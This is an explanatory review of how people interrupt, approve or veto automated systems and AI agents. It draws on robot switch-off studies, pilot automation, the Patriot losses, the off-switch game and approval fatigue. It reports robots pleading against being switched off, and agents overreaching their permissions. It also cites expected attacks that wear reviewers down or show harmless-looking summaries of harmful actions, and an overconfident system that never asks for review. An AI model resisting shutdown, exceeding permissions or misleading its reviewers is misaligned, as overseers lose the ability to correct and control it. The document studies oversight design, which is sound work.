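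| Waits in which the user left the agent's browser tab | 26 | 7 |
| Share of waiting time spent in other tabs | 35% | 13% |
| Median rating of fragmented attention, out of 7 | 6 | 3 |
| Median rating of mental demand, out of 7 | 2.5 | 5 |

The panel kept people on the task, but they found the waits more mentally demanding. They spent some of the effort on the problem itself and some on working out how Sidecar's suggestions related to the agent's work. Five participants thought novelty had contributed to their interest, and a single session cannot show whether the benefit would last. The logs also don't record some distractions, such as a glance at a phone.

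Pu and colleagues argue that waiting for an agent does not fit the standard account of interruption, in which people leave a task cleanly and lose time only when they resume it (resumption lag). An agent may finish, get stuck or need an answer at any moment, so someone who turns to her email still has to keep the agent in mind, and each check interrupts the email as well. Six participants described being pulled back like this, and one said, "your vigilance is everywhere". The researchers did not measure how long people took to resume either task, so the size of this added burden is unknown. It probably grows with the number of agents, and four participants already ran several at once on different tasks.

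The drawbacks of interrupting a machine also affect people who decide not to interrupt it. Six participants used Sidecar to store ideas, prompts or references that they could not send to the agent without interrupting it. "I kind of want to tell it this stuff, but I can't yet," one explained. Holding back makes sense if the idea can wait until the next version, but if it is a correction, the agent may spend the rest of the run building on the mistake.

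## Why can interrupting a machine feel uncomfortable?

People sometimes hesitate to interrupt a machine even when they would lose almost no work and could easily restart it. They may feel that it is unkind to stop a machine that behaves as if it were alive. They may also dislike leaving a task unfinished, fear blame if stopping the machine turns out to be a mistake, or doubt that they understand it well enough to decide.

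Researchers have seldom measured this discomfort directly. More often they have timed how long people hesitate, or suggested discomfort afterwards to explain what people did. Hesitation is weak evidence of discomfort, because someone who waits ten seconds before pressing a button may be upset, curious, amused or unsure where the button is.

### Switching off a robot that pleads

The social explanation has the most direct evidence. Bartneck, van der Hoek and colleagues (2007) had people play the code-breaking game Mastermind for eight minutes in *Daisy, Daisy, Give me your answer do!*. Each person teamed up with iCat, a 38-centimetre robot with an expressive face. The researchers varied whether the robot's suggestions were good and whether it was agreeable. The agreeable version asked politely if it could make a suggestion, while the other insisted that it was its turn.

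Before the game, participants read that they would have to switch the robot off afterwards, and that this would erase its memory and personality forever. When the experimenter told them over a walkie-talkie to switch it off, the robot immediately began to plead. Its speech slowed as the participant turned the dial.

All 38 participants in the analysis switched it off, but some took much longer than others:

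| Average time to switch the robot off | Less agreeable robot | Agreeable robot |
|---|---|---|
| Poor suggestions | 11.8 seconds | 17.7 seconds |
| Good suggestions | 15.3 seconds | 34.5 seconds |

The robot's manner and its intelligence both had a statistically significant effect, but each group had only 8 or 11 people, and Bartneck and colleagues advise great care with the results. They conclude that people saw the more capable and agreeable robots as more alive, reasoning that switching off a lifeless object would not matter to anyone.

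The times run from the instruction until the dial was fully turned, so they include any time spent listening to the robot or answering it. In a radio report by KAZU (2013), Bartneck recalls participants telling the robot that they were sorry but had to do it, and still not doing it. The experiment did not measure discomfort, although his account suggests it. It also had no silent robot for comparison, so it cannot show how much of the delay came from the pleading.

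Horstmann, Bock and colleagues (2018) made that comparison in *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants from switching the robot off?* They had 85 people, nearly all students, spend about ten minutes with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week and answering questions about their preferences. Some met a chatty version that joked and talked about itself, and others met one that kept strictly to the task. The experimenter then told them over a loudspeaker that they could switch the robot off if they liked.

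For 43 participants, the robot responded by saying that it was scared and asking them not to. Thirteen of them (30%) left it on, compared with one of the 42 whose robot stayed silent. Those who did try to switch it off hesitated for these average times:

| Average hesitation | Silent robot | Objecting robot |
|---|---|---|
| Chatty robot | 5.1 seconds | 6.2 seconds |
| Task-focused robot | 4.3 seconds | 14.4 seconds |

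Here the clock started only after the objection ended, so listening to it did not count as hesitation. The times are therefore not comparable with those in the iCat experiment.

The 14 people who left the robot on could give more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, and six did not want to act against its will. Three said they had been free to choose, two wondered whether it would keep interacting with them, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised by its behaviour.

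### What the participants felt

Horstmann and colleagues also asked people how they felt, so their study provides the best evidence on discomfort itself. After participants decided whether to switch the robot off, their average anxiety was 1.74 on a scale from 1 to 4. They also rated their scruples about switching it off on a slider from 1 to 101. The average was 39, but the answers varied widely. Most participants were probably not very troubled, while a minority had serious scruples.

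People liked the chatty robot more, and those who liked the robot more reported slightly more stress. However, people delayed longest with the task-focused robot, the opposite of what Horstmann and colleagues had predicted. They suggest that an emotional plea from a robot that had shown no emotion before puzzled people but did not distress them.

If they are right, hesitation and distress do not always occur together, and the 34.5 seconds in the earlier experiment do not show that anyone was distressed. A few very slow people may also account for much of the 14.4-second average, because times in that group varied widely (the standard deviation was 15.4 seconds). Horstmann and colleagues tested whether the robot's conversational style affected stress, but do not report the same test for its objection. We know that the objection persuaded some people to leave the robot on, but not whether it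 made the others feel worse about switching it off.

Discomfort does not always stop people from acting. Horstmann and colleagues describe an experiment, modelled on Stanley Milgram's studies of obedience, in which an experimenter told people to give a robot increasingly strong electric shocks. Everyone gave the maximum shock, although they showed compassion for the robot and seemed uncomfortable. This may help explain why everyone switched off iCat when told to, while some people left Nao on when invited to switch it off.

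Neither switch-off experiment interrupted a task, because the robot had already finished its work when participants had to decide. Switching iCat off also supposedly destroyed its personality. Bartneck later told Popular Science, for *Humans have a hard time ‘killing’ robots*, that people hesitate particularly when a robot would lose its memory or personality. Pausing a parking assistant erases no memory or personality, and the car does not plead with the driver. The social explanation is therefore most plausible for machines that talk about themselves, and it would need testing on a machine that is still performing a task.

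### Operators who never took over

Social norms can also discourage people from interrupting a conversation between a machine and another person. In *Evaluation of a semi-autonomous attentive listening system with takeover prompting*, Kawai, Lala and colleagues (2024) built an on-screen character that listens to people talk about their lives and responds with short remarks and questions. A remote operator could listen in, take over by clicking a microphone icon, and speak through the character.

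In the first pilot tests, Kawai and colleagues told operators to take over whenever they felt the speaker was losing interest or the conversation was breaking down. Nearly half of the operators never did, even during long silences. Speakers rated this version no better than one with no operator.

Kawai and colleagues offer three possible reasons. The operators may not have had time to get used to the system, may have felt it was rude to interrupt a conversation, or may have been unable to tell when to step in. These explanations were not tested against each other in the pilot studies. Only the second implies that taking over felt uncomfortable, and even then the discomfort would come from interrupting the person who was talking, not from stopping the machine.

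The researchers then added a message prompting the operator to take over and giving the reason, for example that the speaker had been silent for more than four seconds or that the character had given three stock replies in a row. In 20 eight-minute sessions, the operator took over a median of 4.5 times, usually for only a few seconds. These speakers rated the character as significantly more empathetic and interested than speakers with the fully automatic version did, but their ratings of its naturalness and timing were not significantly higher.

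This does not show that the prompts removed the operators' reluctance, because the same person operated the system in all 20 sessions, knew the purpose of the experiment and was told to take over only when prompted. A fairer test would give new operators the same freedom as in the pilots and show the prompts to only half of them.

### The pull of unfinished tasks

A person may dislike stopping a task before it is done, even if nobody minds being interrupted. In 1926 the psychologist Kurt Lewin proposed that forming an intention creates an inner tension that lasts until the person has carried it out. Two studies inspired by him reported effects that this tension might produce. Bluma Zeigarnik reported in 1927 that people remember interrupted tasks better than completed ones (the Zeigarnik effect). Maria Ovsiankina reported in 1928 that people tend to resume interrupted tasks without being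 told to (the Ovsiankina effect).

Only the second effect has held up. Ghibellini and Meier, in *Interruption, recall and resumption* (2025), combined the results of 59 publications on the two effects. In the 38 that allowed the most common memory comparison, people recalled 0.99 interrupted tasks for every completed one, so interruption did not improve recall.

Zeigarnik's own figure of 1.90 is high partly because of how she averaged. She calculated each participant's ratio of interrupted to completed tasks recalled, then averaged those ratios. Suppose one person recalls eight interrupted tasks and four completed ones, and another recalls four and eight. Their ratios are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25, although together they recalled 12 tasks of each kind. Averaging the numbers of tasks first lowers Zeigarnik's ratio to 1.61, still far higher than most later studies found.

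The evidence that people resume interrupted tasks is more consistent. Across 21 publications, about 67% of people did so when they had the chance. In one online study, players of a game saw a message about a supposed network problem, with an instruction to wait 60 seconds. Most dismissed it and kept playing.

The 67% doesn't clearly show how strong the urge is. Ghibellini and Meier compare it with a chance rate of 50%, but there is no reason to think that half of all people would pick up a half-finished puzzle by chance. Some participants were alone in a room with little else to do. Ghibellini and Meier say that the studies' varied methods make a baseline difficult to calculate, and they treat the figure as only indicative.

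Even if people have a strong urge to finish their own tasks, they may not feel it about a machine's task. In these studies, somebody else interrupted participants while they were working. A user who stops an AI agent is interrupting the machine's work, often because she no longer wants it finished. She may even have met her own goal. Some of the people who interrupted Claude Code, for example, already had enough help to continue alone, and it would be odd if they felt they had left something undone.

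In the closest study in the meta-analysis, from 1954, 88 students worked on puzzles in groups. They recalled 25% more interrupted puzzles than completed ones, which suggests that a shared goal can stay on a person's mind. But the study measured memory, the less reliable of the two effects, and the other group members were human. Another study in the meta-analysis found that people promised money for taking part resumed their tasks noticeably less often, so someone paid to supervise a machine may feel less urge to see its work completed.

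The discomfort in this explanation is only a hypothesis. A person can resume a puzzle because she enjoys it, without feeling any unpleasant tension. To test the idea with machines, researchers could have some people start a long automated job and others watch a job that a stranger had started. They could stop both jobs at 90%, tell everyone that nobody needed the result, and record who restarted the machine and how tense each person felt.

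### Who gets the blame

Fear of blame gives people a practical reason not to interrupt a machine. Suppose a worker stops a production line because of a strange noise. If the noise was harmless, everyone can see the hour of lost production and knows who caused it. But if stopping the line prevented an accident, nobody can be certain that there would have been one. She may conclude that she has more to lose from a needless stop than from keeping quiet.

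Her fear makes sense only if people blame those who overrule a machine and turn out to be wrong. Two survey experiments with nationally representative American samples tested this in a legal setting. Overall, respondents did not blame a judge more for going against an algorithm's advice, or less for following it. But respondents who tended to trust elites blamed a judge more for disagreeing with the algorithm.

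People who override a machine may expect to be blamed if the decision goes wrong. In Kentucky, the economist Alex Albright found that an algorithm's recommendation of leniency made judges about 50% more likely to be lenient in borderline bail cases. Albright believes that judges expect less blame for a bad outcome if they followed the recommendation. A judge who overrides it gives up that protection. This explanation is plausible, but Albright inferred it from the judges' decisions, and some judges may have followed the recommendation because they trusted the algorithm's assessment more than their own.

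Other studies differ on how much a machine shields people from blame. According to MIT IDE's *The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a summary from a research centre on the digital economy, AI input makes users seem less responsible for racially biased decisions. Yet in experiments on mistakes made by a person and an AI working together, people held the human more responsible than the AI, even when they were that human and had done nothing wrong. In another experiment, managers preferred to share responsibility with human advisers, who can be blamed, rather than with an algorithm, unless they thought the algorithm was socially competent.

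Having an override may also expose a person to blame for not using it. The American Council on Science and Health's *The Illusion of Control* describes two small online studies of self-driving cars. In the first, with 97 Americans, most people wanted a manual mode even if it cost 10% more and the car drove much better without them. The second gave 136 Norwegians a scenario about the owner of a fully autonomous car, and the article concludes that a manual mode shifts blame from the AI to the human. If so, buyers who pay extra for a manual mode become easier to blame, and fear of blame could push them to intervene more.

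These studies examined who is responsible after something has gone wrong, not what an operator feels when about to interrupt a machine, so the link between expected blame and discomfort is an inference.

Many employers in dangerous industries, such as oil and construction, try to remove the fear of interrupting work by granting stop-work authority, which lets any worker halt a job that seems unsafe without being punished. Colleagues may still resent the delay, and the worker may feel foolish after a false alarm. Workers must also still decide whether a doubt is serious enough to stop the job.

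Toyota's assembly lines reduce the burden on the individual worker by letting her report a problem early and share the decision to stop. When she pulls the cord above the line, it first summons a team leader, and the line halts only if the two of them cannot solve the problem before the car reaches the end of the workstation.

### Doubt about one's own understanding

A person who expects no blame may still hesitate because she does not understand the machine. She may not know how to stop it, or she may know how but be unsure whether its behaviour is wrong.

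Both kinds of doubt appear in the experiments described above. One of the people who left Nao on said she was not sure how to operate it. Her worry was reasonable, since 35 of the 71 people who tried to switch it off needed more than one attempt and 11 needed help from the experimenter. Kawai and colleagues give doubt about the situation as one of three explanations for their operators' silence. The same doubt may also have affected the older drivers in Mok and colleagues' simulator, who noticed the car weaving but rated its driving above their own.

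None of these studies measured how uncomfortable the doubt was. An operator who cannot tell whether a conversation has broken down may feel anxious, or may listen contentedly because nothing seems to require action. Researchers could tell which by asking operators during the task how confident and tense they feel, and comparing the answers with when they step in.

### When doing nothing feels worse

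Waiting can be uncomfortable too. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) asked 24 people to act as remote supervisors. They watched video feeds from three, five, seven or nine automated cars at a time and could assign any car that seemed stuck to another, imaginary operator.

Each feed had a timer showing how long the car had been stopped and a short message giving the reason, such as congestion. After ten seconds, the border of the picture usually turned amber. Participants had been told that amber meant the car had stopped but would probably move again.

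Once in each 15-minute session, the researchers left out the amber alert during a long stop. People intervened more often without the alert, both when the car needed help (p = 0.004) and when it did not (p = 0.002), although the researchers had expected them to miss more cars that needed help. The alert therefore reduced both unnecessary and necessary interventions.

Bogg and Birrell explain the urge to step in by combining the Zeigarnik effect with action bias, a preference for doing something over watching and waiting. They argue that a stationary car is an unfinished task that creates tension until somebody resolves it, but they measured neither the tension nor the bias. The Zeigarnik effect is also weak support, because it concerns memory and Ghibellini and Meier found no general evidence for it. Lewin's idea of tension fits better, but it could equally explain why somebody refuses to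 stop a machine before it has finished. The theory therefore needs to specify whether to expect too much intervention or too little.

As further support, Bogg and Birrell report that people were much more likely to intervene in longer stops (a correlation of 0.83). This could happen even if the urge never grew. If a participant has a constant 1% chance of intervening each second, the total chance is 18% for a 20-second stop and about 39% for a 50-second stop, because there is more time to act.

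Bogg and Birrell conclude that the amber alert reassured people, but its absence may have alarmed them. Participants had learned to expect amber after ten seconds, so when the border stayed green beside a car that was clearly not moving, they could reasonably suspect that the software had failed. Testing a group that never had amber alerts would help separate the two explanations.

Lack of information explains much of the behaviour, without the need to assume a general bias towards action. More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while a car was picking up or dropping off passengers. These stops averaged 45 seconds, and the supervisors could not tell whether the passengers were making progress. One participant said that as time passed without news, they began to doubt that the stop was deliberate and increasingly suspected a malfunction. Several participants suggested a camera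 inside the car or more frequent messages.

Participants usually followed a clear message. They helped 92% of the time when a car requested help and left it alone 94% of the time when it did not. They could mostly resist any pressure they felt to act as long as the software gave them a reason to wait.

Doubt can therefore lead people either to hold back or to step in, and the difference may depend on what stepping in requires. The remote supervisors only had to pass the car to someone else. The drivers in the JARI simulator had to take over while the car was overtaking, and when they wanted to intervene, they held back about twice as often as they acted. These were different people in different situations, so the comparison is only suggestive. Bogg and Birrell could test this explanation by repeating their experiment but making participants drive every car they flag.

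## Should a system ask first, or act unless it is vetoed?

A person who hesitates gives the system no answer. Under management by consent, the action waits until she makes up her mind. Under management by exception, it goes ahead without her. The two arrangements also make different demands on her time and attention:

| | Consent | Exception, with a veto window |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Each action waits for an answer, however long that takes | Each action waits until the window closes |
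| Workload | She answers every request | She watches the proposals and answers only the bad ones |
| If she misses the request | Nothing happens | The action goes ahead |
| If she reads it but misses the error | The action goes ahead with her approval | The action goes ahead |
| Responsibility | Somebody said yes | Silence could mean agreement, distraction or absence |

Suppose an AI agent takes 200 actions a day, one after another. If it asks its user for approval before each action, and each request takes her 20 seconds, including the time to find her place in her own work again, she spends 67 minutes a day on requests. If the agent instead waits ten seconds before each action to give her a chance to veto it, she spends no time on the proposals she ignores, but the waits delay the agent by 33 minutes a day. If she reads every proposal before the ten seconds are up, she saves little time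 compared with approving each action.

### What pilots want and what they notice

The airline pilots surveyed in Olson and Sarter's *Automation management strategies* strongly preferred automation that asks first (management by consent), and most often gave control as the reason. They leaned towards automation that acts unless vetoed (management by exception) when time was short, their workload was high or the task was not critical. But 78.2% had been surprised by automation at some point, so a pilot may approve an action without knowing what the aircraft will do next.

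In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested how well consent works. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight descents while responding to clearances, which are instructions from air traffic control. Each descent contained a different conflict that the pilot should have noticed before letting the automation proceed.

Some of the conflicts were goal conflicts, in which the clearance itself made no sense. An earlier paper, *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (Olson and Sarter, 1999), gives the example of a clearance to descend to an altitude above the aircraft. Others were implementation conflicts, in which the clearance was sensible but the automation did more or less than the pilot expected, or carried out the clearance in an undesirable way.

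Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They did particularly badly with implementation conflicts, which they were most likely to miss when the automation did more than they expected.

*Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes a case in which pilots can miss a change they didn't request. When a pilot enters a new landing runway, some flight computers also delete the altitude restrictions programmed for the descent. The designers assumed that a new runway often means landing from the opposite direction. But if the aircraft is only moving to a parallel runway, air traffic control still expects it to follow the restrictions. Pilots tend to check that the automation has done what they wanted, so a pilot in this situation sees that the runway is correct and has no reason to check whether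 the restrictions are still there.

Pilots can miss an error even when the information they need is displayed. In one simulator study that Olson cites, nearly 25% of the pilots who opened the page they needed to detect an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers. In another, from 1999, a system loaded clearances into the aircraft's computers automatically, which saved the pilots work but left them less aware of the aircraft's current state. They were less likely to notice the impossible descent, and when the aircraft unexpectedly climbed, they responded late or did the wrong thing, such as looking for a fault in the autopilot.

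Pilots also detected conflicts less well if they had high trust in air traffic control or low trust in automation, according to Olson's (1999) dissertation, *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems*, which appears to report the same experiment as the 2001 paper. The first result makes sense because a pilot who trusts the controller has less reason to question a clearance. The second is more surprising, and suggests that making people suspicious of a system will not by itself make them better at checking it.

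This evidence doesn't show that management by exception would have worked better, because the 2001 experiment examined only management by consent. A pilot who misses a conflict when the system asks for her approval seems unlikely to catch it when the system doesn't ask. Pilots preferred exception under time pressure, which is also when they were worst at detecting conflicts. Exception would save them the effort of answering but wouldn't remove the conflicts.

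Asking for consent can also make people responsible without giving them real control. Olson describes a "double bind" in which a pilot is responsible for the flight but lacks the authority to override the automation. A pilot who approves a clearance without being able to see the conflict is in a similar position. She has the authority to refuse but sees no reason to, and her approval is on record.

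Under management by exception, a person who steps in early has little evidence that anything is wrong, but waiting for better evidence leaves less time to act on it. Dekker and Woods explored this dilemma with controllers, pilots and dispatchers in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, which examined proposals to let aircraft choose more of their own flight paths while controllers handled only the exceptions.

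### The Patriot losses of 2003

In air defence, the time left for a veto may be too short for any judgment. The Patriot, an American missile system, can identify and engage targets largely by itself. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three airmen.

The Register (2004) describes both losses. The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March, local time. The second was a US Navy F/A-18 returning to its carrier on 2 April. The British defence minister's report on the Tornado attributed the loss to a "system error" linked to a failure of the equipment that identifies an aircraft as friendly. It also described inexperienced troops who relied heavily on technology for their decisions and lacked equipment that could have helped them recognise the Tornado.

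The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, later reviewed the Patriot's performance. According to SpaceNews, a summary of its report found that the systems had too much autonomy, which probably contributed to the losses, and that their operators should have played a greater role in choosing targets. The summary also blamed poor identification systems and the inability to combine the Patriot's radar data with data from other sensors.

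Suppose an unknown object is 40 kilometres away and approaching at one kilometre per second. The crew has at most 40 seconds to notice it, identify it and stop the system from firing, and less if the interceptor has to launch well before the object arrives. If the screen wrongly labels the object as hostile, and checking with another unit takes a minute, the crew can veto the launch but can't find out in time that the label is wrong.

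These numbers are only illustrative. The official findings criticise the system's autonomy and the poor information. The claim that the crews also needed more time is an inference. A longer window would probably have helped only if the crews could have used it to get better information.

Requiring consent for every shot could also have led to deaths, because an incoming missile keeps approaching while the crew decides. The Patriots appear to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, according to the Fox News article *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. One compromise would be to let the system engage ballistic missiles unless the crew objects, but require consent before it fires at an aircraft. However, the system would first have to tell missiles from aircraft, and both losses began with a misidentification.

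### When a veto is worth having

A veto is worth having if the harm it prevents outweighs the delay and the good actions it blocks by mistake. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) offers a simple model for weighing these.

In the game, a robot is considering an action that has some value *U* to a human. *U* may be positive or negative, and the robot does not know it exactly. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed, which yields *U*, or switches it off, which yields 0. The robot's incentive to wait is

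*Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)*

where E means the expected value and π(*U*) is the probability that the human allows an action worth *U*. A perfectly rational human allows good actions and blocks bad ones. In that case Δ is never negative, and it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues wanted to know when a robot would have a reason to leave its off switch working. A designer can use the same reasoning to decide when to give people a veto. Suppose an action has an 80% chance of being worth 10 and a 20% chance of causing a loss of 20:

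- Acting alone: 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = **4**
- With a perfect veto: 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = **8**
- With a person who is wrong at rate *e*, about good and bad actions alike: 0.8 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.2 × 20 × *e* = **8 − 12*e***

If the time and delay of each review subtract 1, the last figure falls to 7 − 12*e*, which is better than acting alone only if *e* is below 0.25. With a person who approves everything, the result is 4 − 1 = 3, so the system would do better without her.

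Refusing a good action and approving a bad one do different amounts of harm. If *r* is the share of good actions the reviewer refuses and *m* is the share of bad ones the reviewer misses, the veto is worthwhile when 8*r* + 4*m* is less than 3. A reviewer who never refuses a good action can miss almost 75% of the bad ones and still be worth asking. But a reviewer who refuses 40% of the good ones is not worth asking, even if they catch every bad one. Good actions are four times as common here, so an overcautious reviewer can do more damage than a careless one.

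The calculation assumes that the person wants the same thing as the system's designer, that she can tell what an action is worth, and that each decision stands alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example where the second assumption fails. A self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not show the child an off switch, because the child cannot judge the driving.

A constant error rate is also unrealistic. In one version of the game, people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake:

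*π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U ÷ β))*

where a larger β means a less reliable person. With β = 10, the person in the example refuses 27% of the good actions but approves only 12% of the bad ones, because the possible loss is twice the possible gain. After the cost of review, she yields about 4.4, slightly more than the system acting alone. This version suits someone who recognises danger when she sees it. It does not suit someone reading a long line of similar requests, in which the harmful one looks like all the others.

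Whether a system asks also depends on its estimate of its own reliability. If it estimates that only 1% of its actions are bad when the true figure is 20%, it will calculate that a perfect review would save 0.01 × 20 = 0.2. That is less than the cost of asking, so it will never ask, even though a perfect review would really save 0.2 × 20 = 4. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly concludes that when people make mistakes, a robot will defer to them only if it is uncertain about what they want. But *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out that a very uncertain robot will defer so often that it is too inefficient to be useful.

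### Irreversible losses and late vetoes

The model also helps with the choice between consent and exception once it allows for a person who does not always answer. Suppose she judges perfectly when she looks, but looks only half the time, and each look costs 1. Under consent, an unanswered request lapses and is worth 0. The chance of a bad action stays at 20%, but the size of the loss varies:

| Loss from a bad action | Act alone | Veto window | Consent |
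|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (easily undone) | **7.6** | 7.3 | 3.5 |
| 20 (costly) | 4 | **5.5** | 3.5 |
| 100 (irreversible) | −12 | −2.5 | **3.5** |

When the loss is small, even a perfect reviewer doesn't prevent enough harm to justify involving her. When it is moderate, checking is worthwhile, but if nobody answers, acting is still better on average than doing nothing. When it is very large, acting without an answer is worse than doing nothing.

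If the person always answers eventually, consent yields 7 minus the loss from waiting. In the middle row, consent would then beat the veto window as long as that loss averages less than 1.5. A company that can wait until Monday to reorder stock has less need of a veto window than one that will run out on Saturday.

Irreversible losses also make inattention much more dangerous. In the bottom row, a person who approves everything turns an expected gain into a loss of 13, because the system relies on her to refuse.

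A veto that comes too late prevents nothing. In the original example, if a fraction *l* of a perfect judge's vetoes arrive late, the result is 7 − 4*l* after subtracting the cost of review, so her veto is worthwhile only if fewer than 75% arrive late. If they all do, the result is 3, the same as for someone who approves everything. These figures hold only if stopping late does no extra harm, which is not the case when a car is halfway through overtaking a lorry.

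### Approval fatigue

Reviewers have limited attention, and *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that each extra request uses some of it up, so a system that asks more often also makes its reviewer less accurate. The calculations so far have left this out by keeping the reviewer's error rate constant. If she errs on 10% of requests in the morning and 30% by late afternoon, her afternoon reviews in the example yield 3.4, less than the 4 from no review at all.

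Reviewing every request gets harder as the number of agents grows. If ten agents each send one request a minute, their supervisor has six seconds to review each one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that review may stop working long before anyone notices. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear reviewers down or to show them harmless-looking summaries of harmful actions.

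Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate does not show that users have stopped paying attention. Suppose 70 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. An attentive user who refuses exactly those 70 accepts 93%, but so does an inattentive user who refuses 70 at random, which stops about five harmful actions and lets the other 65 through.

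If an agent rarely proposes anything bad, an attentive user should accept almost everything, so even a 99.9% acceptance rate could be correct. The rate doesn't show whether she refuses the right requests, which is what matters. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, adds that repeated approval isn't a reliable sign of trust either, because it may reflect habit, fatigue or the need to get on with the job.

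There is better evidence that the prompts themselves cause trouble. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of file problems involving AI agents and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let actions through without prompts, which spared them hundreds of questions per session. In 31, the prompt was uninformative. For example, a request to run a script called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. Thinking about the request for a minute before approving it may tell the user nothing more about that code.

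Asking people less often does not necessarily make them more careful. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) tested a design in which users wrote rules in advance about what an agent could do, including which actions it had to ask about. The researchers compared how often this design and two others blocked overreach, meaning actions beyond what the agent should have done. Users saw fewer prompts about overreach under their own rules than under the other designs, but they approved more of those actions. Of the 148 that went ahead, users had approved 133, and the other 15 had run automatically.

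Fatigue alone would produce the opposite result, since people who see fewer prompts should have more attention for each. Part of the explanation may be that participants who strongly objected to an action could presumably forbid it outright, so the prompts went to people who were less opposed to it. Some participants may also have felt that writing the rules had already dealt with the risk. In either case, an "ask me" rule only postpones a decision that the user still has to make well.

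### How to tell whether approval is real

If the acceptance rate cannot show whether people are checking, an organisation needs another measure. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes several indicators for banks and other financial firms. The paper would count an agent as under human approval only if its logs show that people consider its requests. If the logs show reflexive acceptance, it would classify the agent as more autonomous, whatever the agent's settings.

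How long people take to approve requests is one indicator of whether they read them. A user who accepts a 300-line change in two seconds has not read it. But two seconds is enough to review a request to list the files in a folder, so an average over all requests can mislead. A more useful check is whether the same person spends more time on longer or more dangerous requests. Even then, a slow approval doesn't prove that the user read the request, because she may have left the prompt open while doing something else.

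Edits are stronger evidence of attention. An accountant who sometimes corrects the amount or recipient of a proposed payment has clearly read some of the proposals. Refusals are also evidence, particularly if someone checks a sample of refused and approved requests to see how many decisions were right. If edits and refusals are very rare, the agent may be good, or the screen may make it hard to do anything except approve.

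The most direct way to estimate *m*, the share of bad actions that the reviewer misses, is to plant errors. The organisation occasionally sends her a request that contains a serious mistake, and a safeguard stops the action if she approves it.

Planting even a few errors can help show how often a reviewer misses them. A reviewer who misses at least 25% of errors has at most a 4.2% chance of catching 11 in a row (0.75¹¹ = 0.042), so one who catches all 11 probably misses fewer than 25%. To judge whether the review is worthwhile, the organisation also needs to know how many good actions she blocks, because someone who refused every request would also catch all 11.

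Errors planted to test a reviewer have to resemble real ones. If they are too obvious, she will look better than she is, and if they are too frequent, she may become more alert because she expects a test. Suppose one real request in 1,000 is harmful, but the organisation plants an error in one of every 50 requests. The test then measures her performance when errors are about 20 times as common as usual. Planting fewer errors takes longer but gives a more realistic result.

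A poor result is not necessarily the reviewer's fault. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that productivity targets can discourage scrutiny and that a reviewer who benefits from the output has a reason not to intervene. A clerk whose bonus depends on how many payments she processes may miss a planted error even if she is well rested and well trained.

### Which actions need which arrangement

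The off-switch calculation leads to a general test for an action that is worth taking on average. Reviewing it is worthwhile if

*chance of a bad action × loss × share of bad actions stopped > expected value of good actions wrongly blocked + cost of asking*

In the original example, asking a reviewer who stops 90% of bad actions and wrongly blocks 10% of good ones prevents an average loss of 0.2 × 20 × 0.9 = 3.6. It causes an average loss of 0.8 × 10 × 0.1 + 1 = 1.8, so asking her is worthwhile.

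If review passes this test, the choice between asking first and allowing a veto depends on what should happen when nobody answers. If acting would still be better than doing nothing, a veto window is enough. If it would be worse, the system should get consent first. It should also ask first if the veto window would be too short for the person to use and the action can wait.

| Action | Why | Arrangement |
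|---|---|---|
| Editing code that the user can restore in seconds | Undoing a mistake costs less than constant review | Neither: act and keep a record |
| Reordering a familiar product | A mistake is costly but bearable, and a manager can recognise one | Veto window |
| Paying a new supplier a large sum | The money may be impossible to recover, and the payment can wait | Consent |
| Braking to avoid a collision | Nobody has time to review the decision | Neither: act within limits set in advance |

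In the last case, the driver can still override the brakes, but the car should not wait to see whether she does. Other actions can do great harm, and no available reviewer can judge them. A reviewer's consent offers little protection in these cases, so it is safer not to let the system take such actions until someone can assess them or limit the damage.

Hsu and colleagues similarly rank the actions of financial agents by how easily people can reverse them, from reading data and drafting text to moving money and filing reports with regulators. Other things being equal, they consider even an unsupervised agent that can only read data less risky than one that drafts a bank transfer for one-click approval, though access to sensitive data can change that. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that Microsoft has argued for sending only high-impact or uncertain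 actions to people.

Sorting actions by type has limits because the same type of action can be harmless in one case and disastrous in another. Deleting a file is harmless if the file is temporary, but may be impossible to undo if it is the only copy of a contract. Participants who wrote their own permission rules did not always make the same decision about actions with the same kind of consequence. A system that sends people only the serious cases therefore has to recognise which cases are serious, and an overconfident system will send too few.

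Having the user approve a whole plan also reduces the number of requests, and *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes this as a remedy for fatigue. A user can read one plan more carefully than 40 separate commands. But the Boeing pilots had the most trouble when the goal was sensible and the automation did something extra while carrying it out, which approving a plan would not catch. Irreversible steps may therefore need their own approval even after the user has approved the plan.

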